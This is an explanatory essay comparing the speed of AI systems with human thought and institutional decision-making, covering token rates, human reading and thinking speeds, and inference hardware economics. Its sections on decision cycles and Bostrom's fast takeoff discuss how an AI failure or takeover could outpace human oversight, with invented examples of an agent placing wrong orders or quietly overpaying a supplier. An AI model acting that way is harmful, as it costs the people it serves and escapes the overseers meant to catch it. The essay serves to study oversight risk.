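# How much faster AI systems operate than human deliberation: the estimates and what they imply

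## What is being compared when AI is said to be faster than people?

AI systems write text, run calculations and operate software at a different pace from people, and writers on AI risk have long tried to estimate the difference. It interests them mainly because institutions are slow. Company boards meet only periodically, and parliaments take even longer to pass laws. If an AI system can do great harm between meetings, there is no time to notice the problem, discuss it and then act, as people ordinarily would. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, argues more generally that once AI speeds up its own development, the world will have to settle large questions too quickly for long deliberation or patient trial and error.

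Someone who calls an AI system a hundred times faster than a person may mean that it produces words at a hundred times the rate of human speech, that a hundred copies of it can run side by side, or that it did in three minutes what takes a person five hours. A system can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

### How a language model writes and acts

Most current AI systems have a language model at their core, a program that takes in text and continues it. The model receives text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Models divide the same text differently, and the proportions vary between languages.

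A language model writes its answer one token at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a toy customer-service model that has read the tokens "refund", "order" and "please" and has four possible next tokens. The model scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities: about 64% for looking up the order, 20% for escalating the case, 14% for asking a question and 2% for refusing. A procedure called the decoder then either picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. After the chosen token is added to the text, the model scores the candidates again. Real models repeat the same steps with vocabularies of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

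A model therefore cannot generate the five-hundredth token until it has generated the four hundred and ninety-ninth, and long answers usually take longer than short ones. Diffusion language models are one exception because they fill in many positions at once, but Jin (2026) notes in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that they struggle to match the quality of ordinary models unless they go over the text many times. Jin also trained ordinary models to mark passages that do not depend on each other, so that the software can generate them at the same time.

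A model that only writes text has no effect until somebody reads it. An agent is an AI system that takes a sequence of actions with software tools towards a goal, and an action is one step in the outside world, such as running a command or sending a request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model the user's instructions, and the model generates either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the result to the text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user, which Bolin says can take hundreds of tool calls.

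An AI agent spends its working time partly generating tokens and partly waiting for something outside to respond. A list of files comes back almost at once, but a supplier's reply or a human supervisor's approval may take days.

### Four quantities under one name

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model generates, with each token depending on the ones before it. Dividing it by a human rate of thinking, reading or speaking, also in tokens per second, gives a word-based ratio. But people do not have one speed either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats speed as one of ten broad cognitive abilities and splits it into ten narrower ones, including reading speed, writing speed, arithmetic and two kinds of reaction time. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning that the user never sees, which complicates the model's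 side of the ratio. OpenAI counts these hidden tokens as output, so a short answer that appears after a long pause may have required thousands of tokens.

A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own task. Adding copies does not speed up any of them, but it raises throughput, the total tokens per second that a set of chips generates across all the copies it runs. A hundred copies at 10 tokens per second have a throughput of 1,000, the same as one copy at 1,000 tokens per second. Throughput estimates are often given in human-equivalent workers, meaning the amount of AI output that matches one person's work over the same period, on tasks the AI can do.

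Actions per hour measures how many steps an agent takes in the outside world each hour. It depends on serial speed, how much text the model generates before each step, and how quickly the tools respond. An agent that reasons for ten minutes before every command takes at most six actions an hour, however fast it generates tokens.

The last comparison is of the time taken to finish a whole task, from instruction to result, including errors and second attempts. The task-based ratio is the time a person needs divided by the time the AI system needs. Readers easily confuse the AI's time with the "time horizon" published by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length, in human working time, of tasks difficult enough that the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of eight hours does not measure how long the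 model ran. METR also warns that its human times probably overstate what an expert needs, because the people in its tests knew less about the work than professionals know about their own jobs. A task-based ratio that uses those times will therefore tend to overstate the AI's speed advantage.

Even careful authors switch between these quantities. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists the copying of AI systems separately from their internal processing speed, but uses "processing speed" for both faster sequential computation and more parallel computation. It describes artificial superintelligence in terms of whole tasks. Such a system would outperform tens of thousands of experts who had ten years to work on one problem, and would need perhaps a tenth of that time or less.

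A small example shows how much the quantities can differ. Suppose one firm has a single worker who is a hundred times faster than an ordinary person, and a rival firm has a hundred ordinary people. Nobody sleeps or makes mistakes, so each firm can do a hundred hours of ordinary work every hour. The first job is to check 1,000 unrelated insurance claims, each of which takes an hour of ordinary work. The second is an investigation of 1,000 steps, also an hour each, where every step depends on the result of the previous one. The third is the same investigation with ten laboratory tests along the way, each of which takes 24 hours no matter who orders it.

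| Job | One ordinary worker | One worker at 100 times the speed | A hundred ordinary workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate claims | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Investigation of 1,000 dependent steps | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| The same investigation with ten 24-hour tests | 1,240 hours | 250 hours | 1,240 hours |

The two firms process claims at the same rate, so a supervisor who had to approve each claim would face 100 an hour from either. The hundred workers need nearly six weeks, day and night, for the investigation because only one of them can work on it at a time. The laboratory tests are external waiting time, which is time spent waiting for people, machines, experiments or physical events, and faster thinking does not shorten it. The tests cut the fast worker's speed advantage over one ordinary person from 100 times to about 5 times (1,240 hours divided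 by 250). They also cut the fast worker's average steps per hour from 100 to 4 (1,000 steps divided by 250 hours), even though the worker thinks just as fast.

*Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group, gives the everyday example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

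### Bostrom's fast minds and fast takeoffs

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave the comparison its best-known form. Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The simplest case is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because four hours would give it 40,000 hours of thinking time, or about four and a half years without sleep. At a million times human speed, it could do about a millennium of intellectual work in an eight-hour working day, which would give it 8 million hours, or some 913 years.

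To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem to take "several hours" to reach the carpet, though it falls at its normal speed. "Several hours" is somewhat too long, since a half-second fall would seem to last 5,000 seconds, or just under an hour and a half. Bostrom infers that such a mind would prefer to work with digital objects and would find distance a burden. At a million times human speed, sending a signal to the other side of the globe would take as much subjective time as flying there takes a traveller today. *Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the reading group, reports the writer Kevin Kelly's stronger conclusion that faster thinking cannot speed up progress all that much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes.

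Bostrom distinguishes a speed superintelligence from a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects. Speed helps most with a long series of steps that must be done in order, as in an investigation, while having many intellects helps most with work that divides into independent pieces, such as a batch of insurance claims.

A later chapter of the book covers takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence, which Bostrom classifies by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so political processes can adapt and people can try different approaches one after another. A moderate one lasts months or years, long enough to use existing institutions but hardly long enough to build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, and Bostrom writes that "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game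 is already lost." The outcome then depends on earlier preparations, because people have time for at most a simple act comparable to opening the nuclear suitcase. Bostrom grants that no change this large has ever happened so quickly, but he still expects that a takeoff, if one occurs, will probably be explosive.

A mind 10,000 times faster than ours would not necessarily bring about a takeoff 10,000 times faster than human history would suggest. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals the quality-weighted design effort that goes into a system, divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Speed of thought affects that rate only to the extent that faster machines contribute more design effort. A takeoff is also a growth in ability, which a harmful failure need not involve. For example, an agent could empty a bank account overnight without becoming more intelligent.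 One can therefore doubt that fast takeoffs will happen and still worry about fast failures.

### The decision cycle

How much a system gains from its speed depends on how quickly others can respond. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how quickly language models might one day run, mentions a robotic hand that plays rock-paper-scissors with the help of a high-speed camera. It can win every round because it detects which throw the human is making and completes the winning one in time. The machine only needs to finish its response before the human finishes throwing, which doesn't take great intelligence. Military theorists describe a similar advantage as getting inside an opponent's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

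An institution goes through a similar loop. Its decision cycle is the time from the start of a problem until the institution's decision takes effect, and it has five parts: noticing, passing the matter up, waiting for a meeting, deliberating and carrying out. In an invented example, a company's AI purchasing agent begins to place wrong orders on a Monday. A clerk notices odd invoices two days later, on Wednesday. The clerk tells a manager, who tells a director, which takes three more days. The director concludes that only the board can cancel the contracts, and the board's next meeting is 16 days off. The board deliberates for one day, and shutting off the agent and writing to the suppliers takes four. The whole cycle takes 2 + 3 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 26 days, including one day of deliberation.

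The meeting interval, the time between a deciding body's scheduled meetings, differs from the wait. If this board meets every 30 days, the wait could have been anywhere from zero to 30 days, depending on when the director's message arrived. An emergency meeting would shorten the wait without changing the other four parts.

The claim at issue is that an AI-driven failure would be sudden, meaning that it would be over before the institution completes one decision cycle. A failure is over when the harm is complete or nobody can undo it any longer, since a failure with lasting effects would otherwise never count as finished. If the wrong orders use up the company's credit in five days, the failure is sudden for a board with a 26-day cycle. It is not sudden for a duty manager who has the authority to switch off the agent within an hour of the clerk's discovery, and whose cycle is therefore two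 days and an hour. Whether a failure is sudden depends on who has the power to stop it as well as on how fast it moves.

The definition does not include how quickly the AI thinks. Faster thinking matters only if it shortens the failure, and that depends on how much of the failure's duration is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting on external processes, so a speed ratio alone cannot establish the claim. Because the cycle includes the time taken to notice a failure, the definition also covers some slow failures. If an agent overpays a supplier by a small sum every week for a year and then stops before anyone checks the accounts, the failure counts as sudden. Better audits would help that company more than a board that decides faster.

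## How fast do people think, read and work?

A model's serial speed is easy to measure, but people speak, read and think at different speeds, so a word-based ratio depends on which human speed you use. These range from about 160 words a minute for speech to about 4,200 for one estimate of thought. The choice can therefore change the ratio for the same model by a factor of about 26.

### Speaking, reading and listening

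People speak ordinary English at roughly 120 to 200 words a minute. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) use 160 for speech, the pace that guidelines recommend for narration an audience can follow comfortably, and 120 for an advanced typist. Silent reading is faster, at 238 words a minute for non-fiction according to a review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*

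Listeners normally follow the speaker's pace, so 160 words a minute reflects the narrator's speed as much as the audience's. Experiments with sped-up recordings suggest that people can still understand speech at about twice the normal rate, or 320 words a minute.

The tongue limits how fast people can speak, and the eyes how fast they can read. Working through a problem is closer to thinking than to talking, so most writers on AI prefer to compare models with the speed of human thought, which is much harder to measure.

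### Korba's study of inner speech

The usual figure for the speed of thought is 380 words a minute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses it to estimate how many workers' worth of text AI companies can generate. The underlying study is Korba's *The Rate of Inner Speech*, which appeared in *Perceptual and Motor Skills* in 1990, though some forecasters date it to 2016.

*What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, a review of research on silent self-talk, describes how Korba estimated the speed of inner speech. Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads, then reported the clipped inner speech they had used for each one. Next they expanded those words into a full statement of how they had reached the answer. The clipped version corresponds to about 380 words a minute and the full statement to about 4,200, which is faster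 than anyone can talk.

Each reported word therefore became about eleven words. For example, someone asked who is shortest if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl might think "Ben middle, so Carl", which is four words. A full explanation that spells out the comparisons and the inference might take 44.

Both counts rely on what people remember of their thoughts a moment later. The longer one is also weaker because people explaining themselves add words for the listener, and the procedure doesn't show that those words, or anything equivalent to them, passed through their minds while they were solving the problem. The problems were also short, so the study doesn't show whether anyone keeps up 380 words a minute for an afternoon.

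Other experiments have found inner speech to be hardly faster than talking. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016), 20 adults made up sentences silently and aloud and timed themselves. Silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster. The researchers attributed the difference to the time it takes to move the tongue and lips, and wanted physical measurements to check the self-timing. *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* reports three experiments on pupil size in which people counted silently and aloud and reported the number they had reached. The averages were nearly the same in two experiments (46.9 silently against 45.2 aloud, and 100.4 against 101.7). In the other, silent counts were about 13% higher (33.6 against 29.7). The researchers compared the counts only to check that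 people were following instructions, but a large speed advantage for inner speech seems unlikely given these results.

These results are compatible with Korba's because the participants were doing something different. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) places inner speech on a scale from condensed speech, which has lost most of its sound and grammar, to expanded speech, which goes through nearly all the stages of talking except moving the mouth. Someone silently rehearsing a speech is near the expanded end and goes at close to speaking pace. The figure of 380 words a minute applies to condensed speech.

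Much thinking involves no words. The review of inner language describes studies in which people noted what was in their minds whenever a beeper sounded. They were talking to themselves in about 26% of the sampled moments on average, but individuals ranged from almost none to nearly all. Nedergaard and Lupyan's *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* also reports a range from near constant inner speech to none. Adults who reported little inner speech did worse on a verbal memory task and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed, but they were plainly thinking. Words per minute is therefore a poor proxy for the speed of thought in some people.

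### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, measure the speed of human thought in bits instead of words. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the guesser in Twenty Questions wins routinely, the other player must be able to choose among about a million things (2^20) in the few seconds allowed. That is 20 bits in a few seconds, which is 10 bits per second or less.

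A typist working at 120 words a minute produces about 10 bits of information per second. At five characters to a word, that speed is ten keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Typists slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters, which suggests that they rely on the predictability of English.

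Slow fingers can't fully explain people's low information rates, because people also take in information slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. One record holder took in the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second.

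Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits per second is a round number for a wide range of estimates. Their list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. The estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites 39 bits per second for speech at the level of sounds and about 13 at the level of words.

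The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, suggested in Scientific American that conscious thought has a natural speed limit that neural engineering may never overcome. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains that the estimate measures how fast people make choices that change the outcome of a task. All the existing estimates come from behaviour produced through an ordinary body, so they leave open the possibility that plans or meanings flow faster inside the mind.

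When comparing people with language models, Zheng and Meister's estimate is useful mainly as a check on Korba. At five characters a word and 1 bit a character, 380 words a minute is about 32 bits per second. That may be somewhat low, since clipped phrases are harder to predict than full sentences, but it falls inside Zheng and Meister's range. The same calculation for 4,200 words a minute gives 350 bits per second, 35 times their headline figure of 10. If they are right, anyone who knew the problem could supply most of the extra words in a full explanation, and 4,200 overstates the pace of thought. The higher figure could be right only if something like Jiang's faster inner stream exists, and nobody has measured one.

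### From words to tokens

To compare these rates with a model's, we convert them into tokens. OpenAI's rule of thumb is four tokens to three words, so a person speaking at 160 words a minute produces 160 × 4 ÷ 3 ÷ 60 ≈ 3.6 tokens per second. The last column of the table shows 100 tokens per second, a round number for the serial speed of one copy of a model, divided by each human rate.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Word-based ratio at 100 tokens per second |
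|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, advanced typist | 120 | 2.7 | 38 |
| Speech | 160 | 3.6 | 28 |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 5.3 | 19 |
| Compressed thought (Korba) | 380 | 8.4 | 12 |
| Thought as used in AI 2027 | 600 | 13 | 7.5 |
| Extended thought (Korba) | 4,200 | 93 | 1.1 |

The AI 2027 row comes from a widely discussed scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's supplements, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each would think at 50 times human speed, which Dean equates with 500 words per second, implying a human rate of 10 words per second. The same 500 words per second is 79 times Korba's compressed rate, 188 times the rate of speech, and only 7 times the rate of extended thought, so "50 times" is ambiguous unless the human rate is stated.

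Converting words to tokens adds a smaller error. Technical writing may need three tokens for every two words, which would raise each human rate in tokens by 12.5% and lower the ratios of AI to human speed by about 11%.

For a comparison with thinking, 12 is the most defensible figure in the table, but it rests on one study of short puzzles. It also treats a word of human thought as equal to a word of model output, which Epoch AI warns may not be true. A task-based ratio avoids this assumption by timing whole pieces of work. Speaking speed is the right denominator for a narrower question, such as how long a person would take to say aloud what a model has written.

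### The working week

An AI system can also run for all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times the roughly 40 hours a full-time employee works. This calendar factor is the product of three times as many working hours a day (24 against 8) and 1.4 times as many working days a week (7 against 5).

In Epoch AI's estimate, a person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through 182,400 words, or about 240,000 tokens, in an eight-hour day. A copy of an AI model generating 100 tokens per second without a break produces 8.64 million tokens in 24 hours, about 36 times as many. The copy is about 12 times as fast and runs for three times as many hours. Over a whole week, the ratio rises to about 50 because the person takes weekends off.

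This calculation overstates how much an employee thinks in words, because it assumes they do so at full speed all day. The beeper studies found people talking to themselves only about a quarter of the time. Counting only that quarter would cut the day to about 63,000 tokens, but that would understate the employee's thinking, since wordless thinking also gets work done.

The factor applies when the question is how much gets done over weeks or months, the person works only office hours, and the AI has enough work to fill the nights. If an agent finishes its task at six in the evening and needs a manager's approval to continue, it gets nothing more done until the manager returns in the morning.

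It is also easy to count the gain from working nights and weekends twice. Suppose a job takes an employee one 40-hour week and an AI system four hours. The AI is 10 times faster in working time (40 ÷ 4) and 42 times faster in calendar time (168 ÷ 4). The 42 already includes nights and the weekend, so multiplying it by 4.2 (168 ÷ 40) would be a mistake. The difference between working time and calendar time also matters in thought experiments. The 40,000 hours of thinking that Bostrom's emulation does in an afternoon are about four and a half years for someone who never sleeps, but about 19 years of 40-hour weeks.

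The factor of 4.2 is an average over the whole week, so it is usually the wrong number for a single failure. If an agent starts doing damage at nine on a Tuesday morning and finishes by noon, the staff are at work throughout and the factor is 1. If it starts at five on a Friday afternoon, nobody may look until nine on Monday, 64 hours later. An organisation can avoid this delay by keeping someone on duty around the clock, but each post then takes 4.2 people working 40 hours a week.

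## What limits how fast one copy of a model can run?

The ratios so far are based on an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second for one copy of a model. That speed depends partly on the company running the model, which chooses the chips and how many copies share them. The same model can therefore run several times faster for a customer who pays more. Delays inside the hardware set the upper limit.

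### Prefill and decode

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training and arranged in large tables called matrices. To run the model, chips turn the text into lists of numbers and multiply these by one matrix after another, through dozens of layers, to produce a score for every possible next token. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

A model answers a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chips can work on all its tokens at once. They save intermediate results for each token in the key-value (KV) cache so later passes don't have to repeat the work. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so each needs its own forward pass.

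Every pass moves a lot of data because the weights of a large model do not fit in the small, fast memory inside a processor. They sit in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips beside the processor. *A3C3* (2026) explains that the weights have to move from there to the arithmetic units for each generated token. One transfer of the weights serves thousands of tokens during prefill but only one token per copy during decode, and the arithmetic for one token takes little time.

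Steinhardt (2022), in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*, works through a small example with 16 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers on one NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI. Reading the half gigabyte of weights from memory takes 330 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.6 microseconds, so the chip calculates for only about 0.5% of the time. Newer chips have not closed the gap between arithmetic and memory speed. According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the data they can move per second, rose only 17-fold.

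### An estimate for a trillion-weight model

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a simple model in which each phase takes as long as the slower of two steps, doing the arithmetic or moving the data. This is reasonable because the steps can overlap, with the chips loading the weights for the next layer while they calculate the current one.

One example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA chips. The model has a trillion weights of half a byte each, or 500 GB, and the rack can move 576 TB per second. Reading the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds (500 GB ÷ 576 TB per second), which allows about 1,150 passes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes less than a microsecond. Under these ideal conditions, the rack needs about one millisecond to process a prompt of 8,000 tokens, but 868 milliseconds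 to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens, because each token in the answer needs its own pass.

Real systems are much slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated bandwidth, and every pass has a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds. The delay covers things like communication between chips, starting programs and uneven division of the work. At 30% of the stated bandwidth, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, so a pass takes 7.9 milliseconds and a copy generates about 127 tokens per second. Infinitely fast memory would raise that only to 200, because the delay would remain. Epoch AI warns that the fitted values also reflect effects its model leaves out, so the 5 milliseconds is not a direct measurement of any one cause.

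Tests on another model, GLM-5, support the same conclusion. GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and one copy running alone needs about 21 GB of weights per token. Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) calculate in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* that the memory bandwidth of an eight-GPU server would allow 3,047 tokens per second, but they report that GPUs run far slower than that. The fastest result with ordinary software, for prompts of 8,000 tokens, was 181 tokens per second, even on a larger rack. Ordinary software launches thousands of small GPU programs one after another, and the time between them adds up. TileRT, software that keeps a single program running throughout, reached 340 tokens per second on eight GPUs, but it can serve only one request at a time.

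### Why sharing a chip slows each user

A chip that spends 99.5% of its time waiting for weights can serve more users by batching, which means processing many inputs each time it reads the weights. If the chip in Steinhardt's example processes 256 inputs together, reading takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic takes 400. The chip does 256 times as much work, and each input takes only about a fifth longer. The batch size is the number of copies that advance by one token with each pass. The copies share one set of weights, but each has its own KV cache.

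Each extra copy adds arithmetic and another KV cache to read, so the pass gets longer. Under Epoch AI's model, moving the data for a batch of B copies takes 869 + 0.5B milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 1.5B milliseconds, and the slower of the two determines the speed. These figures assume that every copy reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and that the chips process new prompts while they wait for data during decode. The table leaves out the losses that Epoch AI fitted, so real speeds are lower throughout.

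| Copies in the batch | Tokens per second for each copy | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 766 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 copies, batching multiplies the rack's throughput while each copy loses a third of its speed. After that the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, so further copies add no throughput and only slow the others down. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of programming agents, the turning point comes at about 130 copies. (Small batches would run somewhat faster than the table suggests, because Kimi K2.6 is also a mixture-of-experts model and a few copies do not need all its weights.)

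Batching is therefore the main way to make tokens cheap. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test in which raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6. Running each copy faster raises the cost per token because each GPU produces fewer tokens. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, a tenfold increase in speed for each user, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut the output of each GPU by a factor of about 30, from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Dividing output by speed shows that each GPU went from serving about 236 copies to serving less than one.

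### The k² rule

An operator can also speed up a model by dividing each matrix among more chips, so that each chip has less to read and calculate. Steinhardt calculated that if the operator accepts a throughput k times lower, each copy can run k² times faster this way.

The rule holds because splitting the work more finely reduces each chip's arithmetic faster than its data movement. Each chip multiplies a square block of a matrix, m numbers on a side, by a batch of b inputs. The arithmetic is proportional to m × m × b, while the data to move is proportional to m × m for the weights and m × b for the inputs and results. If the operator makes both m and b smaller by a factor of k, the arithmetic falls by k³ but the data only by k². Moving the data now takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chip finishes in 1/k² of the original time and spends only 1/k of that shorter time calculating. On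 a fixed set of chips, one copy running k² times as fast replaces k³ copies. With k = 2, eight copies at 50 tokens per second become one copy at 200, and total throughput falls from 400 tokens per second to 200.

Steinhardt assumes in the derivation that arithmetic and bandwidth are the only limits, leaving out latency, the delay before any data arrives, which doesn't depend on the size of the transfer. Steinhardt expects the rule to hold only until latency dominates, and latency is already large. Steinhardt estimates that one matrix multiplication on a cluster of A100s takes 4 to 5 microseconds, about 1.5 of which is latency. At that rate, the 160 successive multiplications in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight DeepMind model, take about 0.7 milliseconds per token. Splitting the work more finely cannot shorten the latency, so it could make the model at most about three times faster.

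In the GPU measurements, throughput also fell much more than the rule predicts. A tenfold gain in speed should reduce throughput by a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of 10), but Shan and colleagues found a factor of 30.

### Erdil's model of speed and cost

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why the rule fails by including the delay. After each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results, and this takes longer the more chips there are. In a simplified version of the model, the time per token for a batch of moderate size is

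8 microseconds × layers × (√N − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth of one chip),

where N is the number of chips. The first term is the time spent combining results and the second is the time spent reading weights. The 8 microseconds come from four combining steps per layer, each of which costs 2 microseconds times (√N − 1).

Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, has 140 GB of weights, and each NVIDIA H100 chip reads 3.3 TB per second. With eight chips, each token takes 1.2 milliseconds for combining the chips' results and 5.3 for reading the weights, which gives about 154 tokens per second. The speed peaks at about 235 with 26 chips, when combining takes 2.6 milliseconds and reading takes 1.6. With 104 chips, reading takes only 0.4 milliseconds but combining takes 5.9, and the speed drops to about 159.

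Erdil's full model adds limits on the network between chips, the time it takes to read the KV cache and several ways of dividing the work. For each AI model, it produces a curve showing the lowest cost per token at each speed. The table gives two points on each curve, for H100s rented at $2 an hour and with speculative decoding (explained below). The economical point assumes that customers value a token much more if it arrives faster, an assumption Erdil needed to match what providers were selling. The GPT-4 row relies on an outside account of that model's design.

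| Model | Economical speed (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens at that speed | Batch size at that speed | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 136 | 189 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 247 | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 58 | 122 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 213 | 106 |

The highest speeds are only about twice the economical ones, and they cost far more because the copy has the chips to itself. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fastest setup uses 48 chips, which cost $96 an hour. At 122 tokens per second, a million tokens take about 2.3 hours and cost about $219, which is 167 times the economical price. Running even ten copies together in a batch would cut most of the cost per token without slowing each copy much.

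The model also implies that speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a language model's size, so a language model four times as large runs at about half the speed. This fits well with Google's measurements of its PaLM models, whose best times were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The model also implies that doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% when prompts are short. It helps more with long prompts, because every pass then has to read a large KV cache for each copy.

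### The same chips as 440,000 copies or 1,000

Dean's supplement to AI 2027 works through a future AI company's choice between running a model faster and running more copies of it. It assumes 1,000 hypothetical future chips, each with 17.8 TB of memory and a bandwidth of 720 TB per second. The model has 10 trillion weights of half a byte each, for a total of 5 TB.

To run as many copies as possible, the company loads the model onto every chip. After the weights and 1.8 TB for other purposes, each chip has 11 TB left for KV caches. Dean assumes each copy works with 20,000 tokens of text on average, which takes about 25 GB of cache, so each chip can hold 440 copies, for 440,000 in all. Each pass reads the weights and all the caches, 16 TB together, so a chip can make 720 ÷ 16 = 45 passes per second and each copy generates 45 tokens per second.

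To make each copy fast, the company spreads one set of weights over ten chips and uses it to serve only ten copies, for 1,000 copies in all. A pass now reads about 5.3 TB, and ten chips together move 7,200 TB per second, so each copy generates about 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast as in the first arrangement, but there are 1/440 as many copies, so total throughput falls by a factor of about 15, from 19.8 million tokens per second to 1.35 million. Using Korba's figure of 8.4 tokens per second for compressed thought, the word-based ratio is about 5 in the first arrangement and 160 in the second. A ratio quoted for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the number of copies.

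The calculation assumes that the ten chips can exchange data without delaying each other. Dean acknowledges that the curves do not fully account for communication between chips, but thinks this is unlikely to change them much. Evidence from current chips suggests that it would matter at the fast end. Adding Epoch AI's fitted delay of 5 milliseconds to each pass would slow the slow arrangement from 45 tokens per second to about 37 and the fast one from 1,350 to about 174, making the fast copies less than five times as fast as the slow ones. The figure of 1,350 therefore depends on a shorter delay, which chips and software designed for speed may well achieve by 2027. TileRT has begun to reduce the delay on ordinary GPUs.

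### Several tokens from one pass

If every pass carries a fixed delay, producing more than one token per pass speeds up the model. Speculative decoding does this with a second, much smaller model that quickly drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks all of them in one pass, which it can do because the drafted tokens are already available, like those in a prompt.

The check compares the probabilities that the two models give each token. If the small model gave a token a probability of 50% and the large model gives it 40%, the system keeps the token with a probability of 40 ÷ 50, or 80%. If the large model gives the token at least as high a probability as the small one did, the system always keeps it. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement token from an adjusted distribution. As a result, any given output is exactly as likely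 as if the large model had written it alone.

The gain depends on how often the large model keeps the tokens the small model drafts. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of keeping each one, a pass yields 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 3 tokens on average. Erdil found typical rates between 70% and 90% for models in the Llama family, which would give about 2.5 to 3.4 tokens per pass. At 50% the yield would be 1.9, so a copy may run faster on routine text than on text that is hard to predict.

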